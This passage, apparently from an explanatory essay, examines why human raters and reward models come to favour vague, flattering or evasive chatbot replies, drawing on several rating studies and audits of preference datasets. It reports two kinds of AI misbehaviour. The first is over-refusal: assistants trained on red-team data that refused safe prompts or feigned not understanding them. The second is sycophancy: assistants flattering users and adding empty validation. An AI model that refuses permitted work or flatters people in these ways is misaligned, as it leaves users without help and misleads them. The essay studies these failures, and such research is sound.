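So the kind of conversation people enjoyed most was not the kind they felt they learned most from. We would expect this pattern if ratings sometimes reward empty replies. But Lee gives only the direction of the differences, not their size, and the learning was self-reported. Each person also had only one conversation, with one chatbot, about one kind of problem. The experiment also did not vary informativeness, since an affirming chatbot can give useful advice and a challenging one can ask probing questions without supplying any facts.

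A larger study supports the finding about preference. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues recruited more than 2,400 people to chat with sycophantic and non-sycophantic models, and the participants preferred the models that agreed with them (Stanford, 2026). PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* adds that people often described the flattering models as fair and honest. The team also found that endorsing people's actions influenced them, while a warmer, more informal tone didn't change how strongly the advice did so. Although that test measured influence rather than ratings, it is a reason to treat a friendly manner and agreement separately.

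Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran a set of experiments on sycophantic chatbots, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o in four groups, three of which discussed gun control with a default, a validating or a challenging chatbot (PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*). A later experiment tested whether the effects of sycophancy came from one-sided facts or from validation. The one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable, so validation can make a reply more pleasant without adding information.

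An informative response can be validating too, so validation favours the emptier response mainly when the informative one leaves it out or when the information is unwelcome. For example, a response can't wholeheartedly endorse a business plan and also explain accurately why it will fail.

Vague statements can also please people by seeming to be about them. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a personality test and later handed them all the same personality sketch, presented as each student's individual result. Its 13 statements came mostly from an astrology book, and one described the reader as sociable at some times and reserved at others. The students rated the sketch's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

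Forer did not compare his generic sketch with a specific one, but Sundberg (1955) did make such a comparison in *The Acceptability of "Fake" Versus "Bona Fide" Personality Test Interpretations*. Students who saw a real interpretation of their own test next to a generic one identified their own no better than chance. This resembles a preference pair in which raters choose the vague response about as often as the specific one. The comparison probably applies best to questions about the user's own life. A reader may feel understood by a statement that fits anyone, but few people would find an equally general statement about the Suez Canal insightful.

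### Reading only part of the answer

A specific claim can improve a response's rating only if the rater reads it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 paid raters read 1,000 preference pairs from the "helpful" part of a public Anthropic dataset, with three judgments collected on each pair. The text was blurred until raters moved the mouse over it, so the mouse's position showed roughly where they were looking.

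Raters rarely skipped the beginning of a response but skipped more and more words towards the end. They also skipped more words in the response they rejected, 21.7 on average compared with 15.6 in the one they chose. On average they spent measurable time on 55% of the words. They didn't necessarily ignore the other 45%, since readers pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the".

The model can account for raters who may not read the whole response. If a rater reaches the specific claim with probability a, the claim is worth a × (g − (1 − p) × d × L), because an unread claim gets neither credit nor a penalty. For the careless rater that is 0.7 × a, which is less than the vague reply's 0.3 when a is below about 0.43. A warm or assured opening reaches everyone who starts reading. So a response that puts its only useful fact in the last sentence could lose to an empty one, even with a rater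 who likes facts.

It is unclear whether this happens often. De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters recognise a poor response early and then stop reading it. If so, they skip text because they have already judged the response. Raters who agreed with each other had also read about the same share of the words as raters who disagreed (58% and 57%). That is mildly reassuring, but two people who read only the openings could agree because the same opening misled both. The mouse method also slows people down and may change how they read.

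Close attention doesn't guarantee a sensible choice either. In one example, a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentions mayonnaise and mustard, says mayonnaise "is used as a weapon", and says it has other uses but names none. The paper shows how one rater read these responses. That rater spent a long time on the line about the weapon and chose the response containing it.

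In 54% of trials, raters went back to a section they had already left, and this was more common among raters who agreed. But they went back to the response they chose more often (38% of trials) than to the one they rejected (25%). De Langis and colleagues think raters may be confirming the quality of their choice rather than checking the alternative for faults. A rater who does this is unlikely to find the useful detail in the response they are about to reject.

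### Choices that change on a second look

Some choices don't reflect a settled preference. In an experiment from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response both times in 51 of the 75, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

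A simple calculation shows how much noise this implies. Suppose each person has a settled preference for one response in every pair, and each choice matches it with probability q, independently of the other choice. The two choices then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. If raters would always prefer the informative response on reflection, the emptier one would therefore still win about one comparison in five. A sample of 75 is small, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 78%. But even at the top of that range, a large dataset would contain many content-free winners that nobody had a lasting preference for.

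Noise of this kind pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it can weaken a preference for informative answers but can't turn it into a preference for empty ones. For the emptier response to win more than half the time, something must bias the choices in its favour. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on research that suggests a possible source of this bias. In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form a preference when asked for one, based on whatever considerations stand out, rather than recalling one they already have. Raters comparing two chatbot responses notice tone immediately, but they notice a missing fact only if they know to look for it.

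Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of ratings in the PRISM dataset that the same person had given to nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and in 44 of those the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that this neutral reply can look either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind. That ambiguity makes evasive responses hard to detect.

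The team attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion, mostly about routine content such as greetings, and 14 to preferences that people had formed on the spot. The team had selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the proportions aren't estimates of how common each problem is in rating data. The problem also seems hard to avoid by choosing different raters. In a second dataset, about harmful prompts, demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent people were.

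### People often want a precise answer

Yaniv and Foster (1995) give a good reason to doubt that raters generally like vagueness. In one example from *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, two friends estimate how much the US federal government spent on education in a certain year. One says $20 to $40 billion and the other says $18 to $20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion, so only the wide estimate was right, but most people thought the narrow one was better.

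Yaniv and Foster described such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. People act as if they were minimising

|truth − midpoint| / width + α × log(width)

where α sets how much they dislike a wide range. The wide estimate has a midpoint of 30 and a width of 20, so with α = 1 its score is 0.38 + 3.00 = 3.37 after rounding. The narrow one has a midpoint of 19 and a width of 2, which gives 1.75 + 0.69 = 2.44, and the lower score is better. But a precise answer can't be wrong by just any amount. If the true figure were $30 billion, the narrow estimate would score 6.19 and the wide one 3.00.

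This result counts against the model's assumption that a rater who catches an error always subtracts the same large penalty, L. The people in the example knew the true figure, so they had caught the error, but most still preferred the wrong estimate because it was close and told them more. For near misses, L may be too small for raters ever to prefer a vague answer.

The ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected support the same conclusion. Refusing lowered the rating by 0.95 points, and a factual error lowered it by 0.35. If an answer is worth 1 more than a refusal, this puts L at about 0.37. That estimate is probably too low, because raters missed many errors and different people supplied the error marks and the quality scores. But in the model, L would have to reach 0.7, nearly twice the estimate, before an empty answer could win simply by being safe.

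Anyone can see that $20 to $40 billion is a wide range, but a fluent chatbot answer about "the right balance of light, water and nutrients" doesn't show how imprecise it is. A rater who likes precision may not notice that it's missing, especially if the other response isn't much more specific or puts its details near the end. For some errors, being close to the right answer also doesn't help, since a slightly wrong drug dose can still be dangerous and a wrong name is usually just wrong.

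Raters are therefore most likely to prefer a safe, vague answer when the question is hard, they can check the answer, and they penalize a mistake much more than an omission. People who judge only by how happy they would be with an answer don't seem to penalize mistakes that heavily, and in most public datasets raters favour concrete answers on average. Under a company's written rating rules, the penalty for mistakes can be much heavier.

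## How rating instructions can make non-answers win

In the model of a rater's choice, a specific claim earns a credit, g, for answering the question and loses points if the rater catches a mistake. Written instructions can change both the credit and the penalty. If they tell raters to look only for faults, g falls to zero, and a response that says nothing becomes very hard to beat. The best-documented case is the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Anthropic released in 2022.

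### One dataset, two questions

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters chatted with a language model and at each turn picked one of two replies, from which the conversation continued. For about 73% of the data, they asked for help with a task of their choice and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the rest, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful (red teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. Training then treats the less harmful reply as the chosen response.

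The helpfulness instructions warned against empty replies. In one example, a user with a cat asks how to introduce a new dog, and the assistant says they sound like really cute pets and asks for a description. The instructions describe this as friendly but indirect, because the assistant could start helping without a description. In another example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. Inventing a price of $317 is terrible, replying "I can't do internet searches, so I can't help" is good, and admitting the limitation and then estimating a few hundred dollars is better still. Raters following these rules would penalise invention heavily but still give credit for content. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), an audit of the dataset, summarises the criteria as quality, comprehensiveness and factual accuracy.

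The red-team task was titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". Raters compared replies only on harm, and decided for themselves what counted as harmful. Anthropic had them pick the more harmful reply because it wanted them to push the model as far as they could, and because raters in early trials found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the less harmful reply.

### Why an empty reply is so hard to beat

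When raters give no credit for content, each added sentence can lower a reply's rating but not raise it. Suppose each sentence has an independent 5% chance of containing something a rater finds harmful. A one-sentence refusal then has a 95% chance of seeming harmless, while a ten-sentence explanation of why the request is a bad idea has about a 60% chance (0.95^10). If raters pick at random when both replies seem harmless or both seem harmful, they choose the refusal in about 68% of comparisons.

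Anthropic also discarded comparisons where the rater chose the weakest available preference. If raters had marked every tie that way, only clear differences would remain, and the refusal would win about 93% of them.

In a list of suggestions for their regular raters, Bai and colleagues proposed asking the model for important information and counting factual errors, or at least confident ones, as harmful. A detailed answer to a medical question could then lose to a refusal because of one mistake.

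The data also contained few examples of a better way to decline. The team wanted a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. Their comparisons showed the model what to avoid, but later turns rarely included a skilful response because each red-team conversation continued from the more harmful reply.

Some earlier versions of the trained assistant gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A stock refusal was easy to learn and probably enough to score very well on red-team prompts. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem.

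Reward models learned nearly opposite preferences from the two questions. Those trained mainly on one part of the data did much worse than chance on the other. A non-answer could still lose badly when a user asked an ordinary question. In one test, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and Anthropic's reward models scored a long, subtly wrong explanation much higher than a reply that admitted not knowing and suggested Google.

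### Anthropic's own diagnosis

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that the earlier assistant had often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this ultimately to raters having rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs.

Elsewhere, the paper is less certain, saying that asking only about harm "likely" produced a lot of data favouring evasiveness. A footnote adds that another cause may have been asking raters to choose the more harmful reply instead of the more harmless one. Under either explanation, the raters were following Anthropic's instructions.

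To evaluate the new models, the team changed the instructions so that when two replies were similarly harmless, raters had to prefer the more nuanced, transparent and thoughtful one to the more evasive one. Under this rule, the assistant trained on both parts of the old data had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over one trained only to be helpful. Its harmlessness score also fell late in training, and the team suspects that it was becoming more evasive.

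This is fairly good evidence that one sentence of instructions can change how raters judge an empty reply, but it isn't a clean test because the team had switched to raters from another company, Surge AI, at around the same time. The new rule also applied only to comparisons between trained models, so nobody tested what a reward model would learn from data collected under it.

For training, the team replaced human judgements of harm with those of an LLM judge, which compared two replies using one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the less harmful reply, specifically the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues reported that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive". This result can't be attributed to the judge alone, because the model had already learned from rewritten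 replies that were rarely evasive.

Too much of this training led the assistant to add a different kind of filler to most red-team conversations, stock validation such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one version said no, explained why, and then assured the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

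Some newer prompts for LLM judges also cover only harm. In one from *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the judge answers yes or no to whether a response is offensive, assists a dangerous or illegal act, or gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". An empty response should pass nearly every time, though the prompt may be a reasonable test for harm.

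### What the audit found

Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations from the harmlessness part of the dataset to develop a set of categories. They then labelled the chosen side of about 4,200 comparisons, a random tenth of that part.

| Label | Share of chosen responses | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | The model declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice |
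| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Nonsense, repetition of the request, failure to understand or answer, requests for more information |
| Harmful | 43.7% | The model complies or expresses a harmful opinion, but the alternative was worse |

Nearly four in five of the harmless chosen responses were unhelpful (44.5 out of 56.3). In one case, a user asked for a list of perverse words, and the chosen response was a placeholder for a word from the list.

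These figures don't show how often a non-answer beat a useful and safe reply, because the audit labelled only the chosen responses. If 40% of all the model's replies to red-team prompts were non-answers, about 40% of the chosen ones would be non-answers even if raters had picked at random. Comparing this with the share of non-answers among the rejected responses would show whether raters favoured non-answers. Many of the choices were also sensible given the options, and the auditors call it understandable to prefer a failed reply to a toxic one.

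The argument that rating instructions can give non-answers an advantage is stronger when the prompt is harmless. Some raters asked whether time flows only forwards, or what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Failing to answer these prompts prevents no harm, but the rating question still gave raters no reason to prefer a real answer.

The "unhelpful" label is also broader than "content-free", because it includes requests for more information, which can be the right response to an unclear request. The auditors did the labelling themselves, with one reader per conversation. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, the overall split hardly changed, but the chance-corrected agreement was only 0.50, which for this mix of categories means two readers agreed on roughly 70% of conversations. The overall percentages are therefore more reliable than the label on any one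 response.

### What small models learned from it

The auditors then trained three small, older language models, which they picked because none had been through much safety training. They trained one version of each on only the helpfulness part of the dataset and another on all of it. Each version first learned to imitate the chosen responses, then trained on the preference pairs through direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model. The imitation stage matters here because it teaches a model to copy the chosen responses even when they are poor, while the preference pairs teach only that one response was better than another.

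The test was XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Many of the safe ones contain words that sound dangerous.

| Model | Refusals of safe prompts, helpfulness data only | Refusals of safe prompts, whole dataset | Refusals of unsafe prompts, helpfulness data only | Refusals of unsafe prompts, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
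| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

The red-team data made the models refuse more unsafe requests, as Anthropic intended, but it also taught them to dodge harmless ones. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the helpfulness part said that you can end one at any time, which is poor advice but does answer the question. After training on the whole dataset, it said that it didn't understand the question. GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs after training on the whole dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part.

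Chehbouni and colleagues think the unhelpful chosen responses probably cause such replies. To check, they would have needed to train a model on the dataset without those responses, but the comparison they ran adds the acceptable refusals and the harmful replies at the same time.

They tried removing prompts that mention any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". This lowered refusals of safe prompts to 23.2% for GPT-2 and 21.4% for OPT, but Pythia's rate rose slightly, to 17.2%. So some of the refusals probably happened because the models associated certain words with harm. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans but only 20% of those about older people.

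The counting was crude, since a program looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" in short responses. Results from models this small may also not hold for large ones. In Anthropic's experiments, larger reward models handled the two parts of the data together much better than smaller ones.

By the time of the audit, over 1,000 papers had cited the dataset and developers had used it to train more than 200 models. Of 100 influential papers that cite it, about half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually describing reduced helpfulness as a consequence of making models safer. Some of that trade-off is real, because a model can't both give and withhold instructions for a crime. But a model that says it doesn't understand a question about contracts is less helpful without being any safer.

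### Other ways of asking

For InstructGPT, by contrast, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in the training data, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. They asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A refusal would therefore have had less of an advantage in training.

Another instruction required raters to reward humility about what the model knew. The team suspects this partly explains why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, such as the one about the cannonball and the pumpkin, but they didn't test this by changing the instruction. They also say researchers need to study how instructions and rating screens affect the data and the finished model.

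On OpenAI's evaluation form, raters scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no items. Most of the items were for flagging objectionable content, such as invented facts, violent content, harmful advice or a moral judgement. One was for flagging a failure to follow the instruction, which would catch a blatant non-answer. A vague reply that stayed on topic could probably pass all eleven items, so raters could mark it down only in the overall score.

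When raters judge each quality separately, they are less likely to rate a response as helpful just because it is harmless. NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer datasets, for instance, have separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. In BeaverTails, a safety dataset built from Anthropic's red-team data, raters ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

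For their audit, Chehbouni and colleagues trained a classifier on their own labels. It marked 19% of the harmless responses in BeaverTails as unhelpful, compared with 79% of Anthropic's chosen responses. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in more than their rating questions, and the classifier correctly identified only 52% of the acceptable responses in Anthropic's data. Separate ratings also help only if training uses both. A reward model trained on the harmlessness ranking alone could again favour non-answers.

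Raters also need a way to reject both responses. Anthropic's helpfulness instructions told raters to click near the middle of the scale when both replies had serious problems, and discarding the weakest preferences would have removed some of those pairs. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of replies, lets voters declare a tie. A "both bad" button could have kept many of the harmful chosen responses, and pairs of equally empty ones, out of the red-team data. It would help less when an empty reply is paired with a harmful one, because the rater has a clear winner. The button's effect on empty answers seems to be untested.

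The same seems to be true of written justifications like those in HelpSteer3-Preference. A rater who has to explain a choice might notice that the preferred response contains nothing useful, or might just praise its tone. A reader of the justification could at least tell which had happened.

Expertise could make raters more or less likely to favor vague answers. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip tasks that required knowledge they lacked. In the model of the rater's choice, experts catch more errors, which helps vague answers on hard questions. But experts should also be better at noticing what an answer leaves out, which the model doesn't include. Nobody seems to have compared how expert and non-expert raters judge empty answers.

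Pay and time pressure may matter too. Most of Anthropic's comparisons came from workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who were paid per task and so had a reason to finish conversations quickly. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters on only about 63% of comparisons. Haste would make it easier to overlook missing content, but Anthropic didn't test the effect of pay by varying it.

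### Rules for models and rules for raters

Developers have since published rules that discourage vague answers, though these describe how a model should behave. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should generally avoid being deliberately vague, but that openly declining to answer doesn't have to be vague.

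Even a clear ranking of right answers, non-answers and wrong answers doesn't determine how often a model should decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Answering then scores better on average than declining only if the chance of being right is greater than L / (1 + L). That threshold is 50% if L is 1 and 90% if L is 9. The ranking is the same in both cases, but a model trained with the second penalty would decline far more questions.

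The rules a company publishes for its model's behaviour do not show what it tells its raters. Rating instructions are usually in a separate, detailed document that the developer and a data supplier agree on. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully public human preference data and an account of how it was collected. A company could therefore tell its model not to be vague while asking its raters a question that rewards vagueness, and outsiders could not detect this from the published rules.

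## What raters reward across public datasets

Anthropic's red-team data is an extreme case, because its raters had no reason to give credit for content. Raters for most public datasets were asked broader questions. Researchers have compared these datasets using regressions like the one described earlier, which estimate how much a feature of a response changes its chance of winning when length stays the same. Raters favour concrete answers in most of these datasets, but not all, and some of the largest effects are weaker evidence about vagueness than they first appear.

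### Letting a program find the features

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets. Earlier audits had mostly started from a list of suspected features, such as length or flattery. This team also wanted to find features nobody had thought to look for, so they used a program to extract them from the response pairs.

The program first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then subtracts response B's embedding from response A's. The result represents how the two responses differ, but in a form people can't interpret.

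A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then breaks this record into simpler parts. It compresses each difference into 32 numbers, called features, and rebuilds the original difference from them. On average, only four of the 32 can be nonzero. In a batch of 100 pairs, training keeps the 400 largest of the 3,200 feature values and sets the rest to zero. This limit pushes the network to learn differences that recur across many pairs. A nonzero feature is positive if A shows more of it and negative if B does. If A told the basil owner to let the soil dry out and B offered only sympathy, one feature might be positive because A gives practical steps, another negative because B dwells on feelings, and nearly all the others zero.

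At this point a feature is only a column of numbers. To name it, the team had GPT-5 read five pairs in which the feature was especially strong and describe how the two responses in each pair differed. They did this five times with different pairs, then tested the five candidate names on 300 other pairs. For each pair, a smaller model read the name and marked which response fitted it better. The team kept the name for which these marks correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if that correlation could have been due to chance. About 20 of the 32 features per dataset survived.

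The last step is to see which features go with winning. For each one separately, they fitted

log-odds(A preferred) = α + β × feature + γ × (length_A − length_B)

and used the result to calculate a win-rate change. This is the difference in A's predicted win rate between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B does, with length held constant. A change of +10 percentage points therefore means that the response with more of the feature wins about 55% of the time, and a change of +44 means that it wins about 72% of the time.

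Movva and colleagues checked the features in several ways. In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices in writing. Of 5,000 explanations, 60% matched at least one of the four or so features active in that pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 features and found all of them understandable and 41 helpful. When the team repeated the analysis of the Helpful and Harmless data from a different random starting point, they found similar features, including one for withholding a substantive answer.

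The features also predict raters' choices. On average, their improvement over guessing was 67% as large as that of a reward model trained on the full text. The figure was 93% for Chatbot Arena and 77% for PRISM, but only 30% for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, so the features don't capture most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset.

### What a dataset is able to measure

Raters can only choose between the responses they are shown. Movva and colleagues call a preference about a feature measurable if the two responses in a pair differ on that feature, and expressed if the feature also predicts which response raters chose. If both responses in every pair were equally vague, the labels would not show whether raters disliked vagueness.

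PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, show how much this depends on where the responses come from. Raters in both received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from many models and often differed in whether they addressed the question at all. On abortion or religion, one response might give information while another was a refusal. For Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to write four responses to each prompt that expressed diverse values. These responses nearly always address the question, but one might recommend a luxury hotel and another a cheap one, or one might give practical steps and another advice about mindset.

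PRISM is therefore useful for studying how raters treat refusals, and Community Alignment is better for comparing practical advice with fluent generalities. Neither dataset's responses were designed to differ only in informativeness.

### The figures on emptiness

The table lists the features from five datasets that are most relevant to content-free responses. Unlike the responses in the other datasets, those from Reddit are comments by people. Movva and colleagues used pairs of comments on the same post in which the winner had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser.

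| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change | Share of pairs with the feature | Favours | Rank in dataset, and how many features were significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 | 18% | Emptier | 4th of 25 (12 significant) |
| Helpful and Harmless | Generic closing question, such as "Anything else?" | +8 | 9% | Emptier | 8th of 24 (15) |
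| PRISM | Generic emotional support, not actionable advice | +7 | 11% | Emptier | 12th of 23 (13) |
| Community Alignment | Broad approach that singles out no element | +3 | 13% | Emptier | 26th of 31 (29) |
| PRISM | Informative answer, not a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% | Fuller | 1st of 23 (13) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions, not ethical or systemic critique | +36 | 24% | Fuller | 2nd of 31 (29) |
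| Community Alignment | Actionable steps over abstract mindset advice | +17 | 15% | Fuller | 8th of 31 (29) |
| Helpful and Harmless | Substantive advice, not brief enthusiastic affirmation | +6 | 23% | Fuller | 6th of 24 (15) |
| Reddit | Brief, non-substantive reply | −12 | 8% | Fuller | Joint 5th of 25 (12) |
| Helpful and Harmless | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a specific answer | −14 | 23% | Fuller | 1st of 24 (15) |
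| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% | Fuller | 3rd of 22 (7) |
| Community Alignment | Cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −25 | 27% | Fuller | 3rd of 31 (29) |

The last column roughly indicates how reliable each figure is. An estimate's precision grows with the square root of the number of pairs behind it, so the ranking is based on the size of each change multiplied by the square root of the feature's frequency. Movva and colleagues used a strict significance test, dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of features in the dataset, which gives about 0.002 for most datasets.

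By this rough ranking, the figures in favour of fuller answers are all well inside the significant group, as are the Reddit and closing-question figures. Emotional support in PRISM is borderline because it ranks 12th and only 13 features passed. The broad approach in Community Alignment is also near the cut-off, but nearly every feature in that dataset passed.

Even at face value, raters favor empty responses only slightly. The largest preference is on Reddit, where an encouraging comment beats a more practical one about 55% of the time. In PRISM, generic emotional support wins about 53% or 54% of the time, but raters chose informative answers about 72% of the time.

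### Easy and hard comparisons

Most of the large figures come from comparisons between an informative answer and an obvious non-answer, such as a refusal or a one-line acknowledgement. These figures are weak evidence of how raters would treat four fluent paragraphs without content.

Raters also dislike some refusals for reasons unrelated to wanting information. The largest effect in Chatbot Arena is a 31-point penalty for refusing the user's request. The team read the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. Responses without sexual descriptions had a 14-point penalty, which remained after the team removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

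Community Alignment offers harder comparisons, and its raters seem to like substance. They preferred actionable steps to advice about mindset, and practical details to spiritual reflections, although both kinds of response attempt an answer. The 36-point figure for concrete suggestions is harder to interpret because the rejected responses were often off topic as well as abstract. In one pair, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response began by saying that sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices. Mentioning sustainability carried a 34-point penalty in this dataset, probably because users hadn't asked about it. Movva and colleagues doubt that the raters were hostile to the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

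Several effects are close to zero when the comparison is simply between more and less practical answers. Giving concrete, actionable suggestions changed the win rate by −1 point in PRISM and by 0 on Reddit. In Helpful and Harmless, responses without any actionable advice lost only 2 points, although this feature appeared in 22% of pairs. Raters in these datasets did, however, strongly dislike certain non-answers.

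The features on the other side of the table are also imperfect signs of an empty response. A response that ends with "Anything else?" may have fully answered the question, so raters who prefer such endings don't necessarily prefer empty responses. An anecdote on Reddit can be informative, since someone who had the same problem with a landlord may describe what happened when they complained, but the same story from a chatbot would be invented. Emotional support in PRISM is closer to validation without advice, but some users may have wanted only support.

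The feature closest to vagueness, as Bharadwaj and colleagues define it, is Community Alignment's broad approach that singles out no element. It raised the win rate by only 3 points, so a response with this feature would win about 51% or 52% of the time. Still, nothing in the data suggests that raters penalised it.

Formatting had a larger effect than any of these. In Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists lowered the win rate by 48 points. If the effects of lists and concrete suggestions added up on the log-odds scale, a vague list would beat a concrete paragraph about 57% of the time. They may not add up, because the team estimated each effect separately. Still, a rater could easily choose an answer with less content just because it uses lists.

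Preferences also differ between raters. Movva and colleagues estimated this variation for each effect in Community Alignment, and calculated that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs to lists. The same calculation implies that about 4% lean away from concrete suggestions and about 11% lean towards cultural or spiritual reflections. The preference for concrete suggestions varied with education, and attitudes to spiritual reflections varied with political views. Raters varied very little in their response to a focus on emotions and empathy, which had almost no effect on average.

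### The same feature in different datasets

Comparing datasets can be misleading because each has its own set of features. Movva and colleagues therefore chose 12 general features and, for 10,000 pairs per dataset, had a language model mark which response showed more of each. Direct, on-topic responses did well in every dataset. Other preferences reversed between datasets. A flippant joke in place of advice helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Helpful and Harmless. Reddit users liked responses that took a critical stance and stressed bad consequences, but raters in Community Alignment disliked them.

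Developers often combine several datasets to train one model. The usual reward model can't represent disagreement between raters, so opposite preferences may cancel out, or the model may learn the preference found in the larger dataset. A developer who adds Reddit comments might give the model a mild preference for encouragement over guidance, even if the paid raters in the other datasets preferred guidance.

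### What the method can miss

These results are all correlations. If warm responses in PRISM tend to come from better models, then warmth will predict winning even if no rater cares about it. Holding length constant doesn't solve this, because responses differ in many other ways. Movva and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that a feature doesn't have to cause raters' choices for a model to learn it. A reward model trained on PRISM would pick up the association with warmth either way.

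The names are also incomplete descriptions of the features, with an average correlation of only 0.33 between a feature and its name. Features with similar names can behave very differently. Chatbot Arena has one feature for a reply that is neutral or noncommittal and doesn't engage, with a change of −2 points, and another for cautious, noncommittal framing, with a change of −21. The second involves disclaimers, hypotheticals and attributing views to other people, which may be what annoyed voters. On Reddit, a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote gained 29 points, while a detailed reply of several sentences with explanations lost 10. The team recommends using the names as a starting point and then reading the pairs.

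The number of features is also a choice, and an analysis with too few could miss rarer kinds of content-free response. For Community Alignment, an analysis with 32 features produced 24 that were distinct and reliably named, while one with 128 produced 72.

The team also filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate raters' choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. This is a more serious gap for the study of vagueness. The model of a rater's choice suggests that vague answers do best when a question is hard and the rater can catch mistakes, and the analysis excludes many of those cases.

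The embeddings also leave out the prompt, so the program can't distinguish kind words to someone whose dog has died from kind words to someone who asked how to fix a tap. Adding the prompt hardly improved predictions on average, though it helped somewhat with Helpful and Harmless. A feature with no average effect could still help on one kind of prompt and hurt on another.

### Repairing labels by flipping them

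A developer can use a feature to find bad labels and change them. Movva and colleagues tried this with the refusals in Chatbot Arena. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the result.

On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the reward model picked the safe response 8.9% of the time without the swaps, below the 25% expected from guessing. After 1,000 swaps, it did so 46.2% of the time. Its results on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

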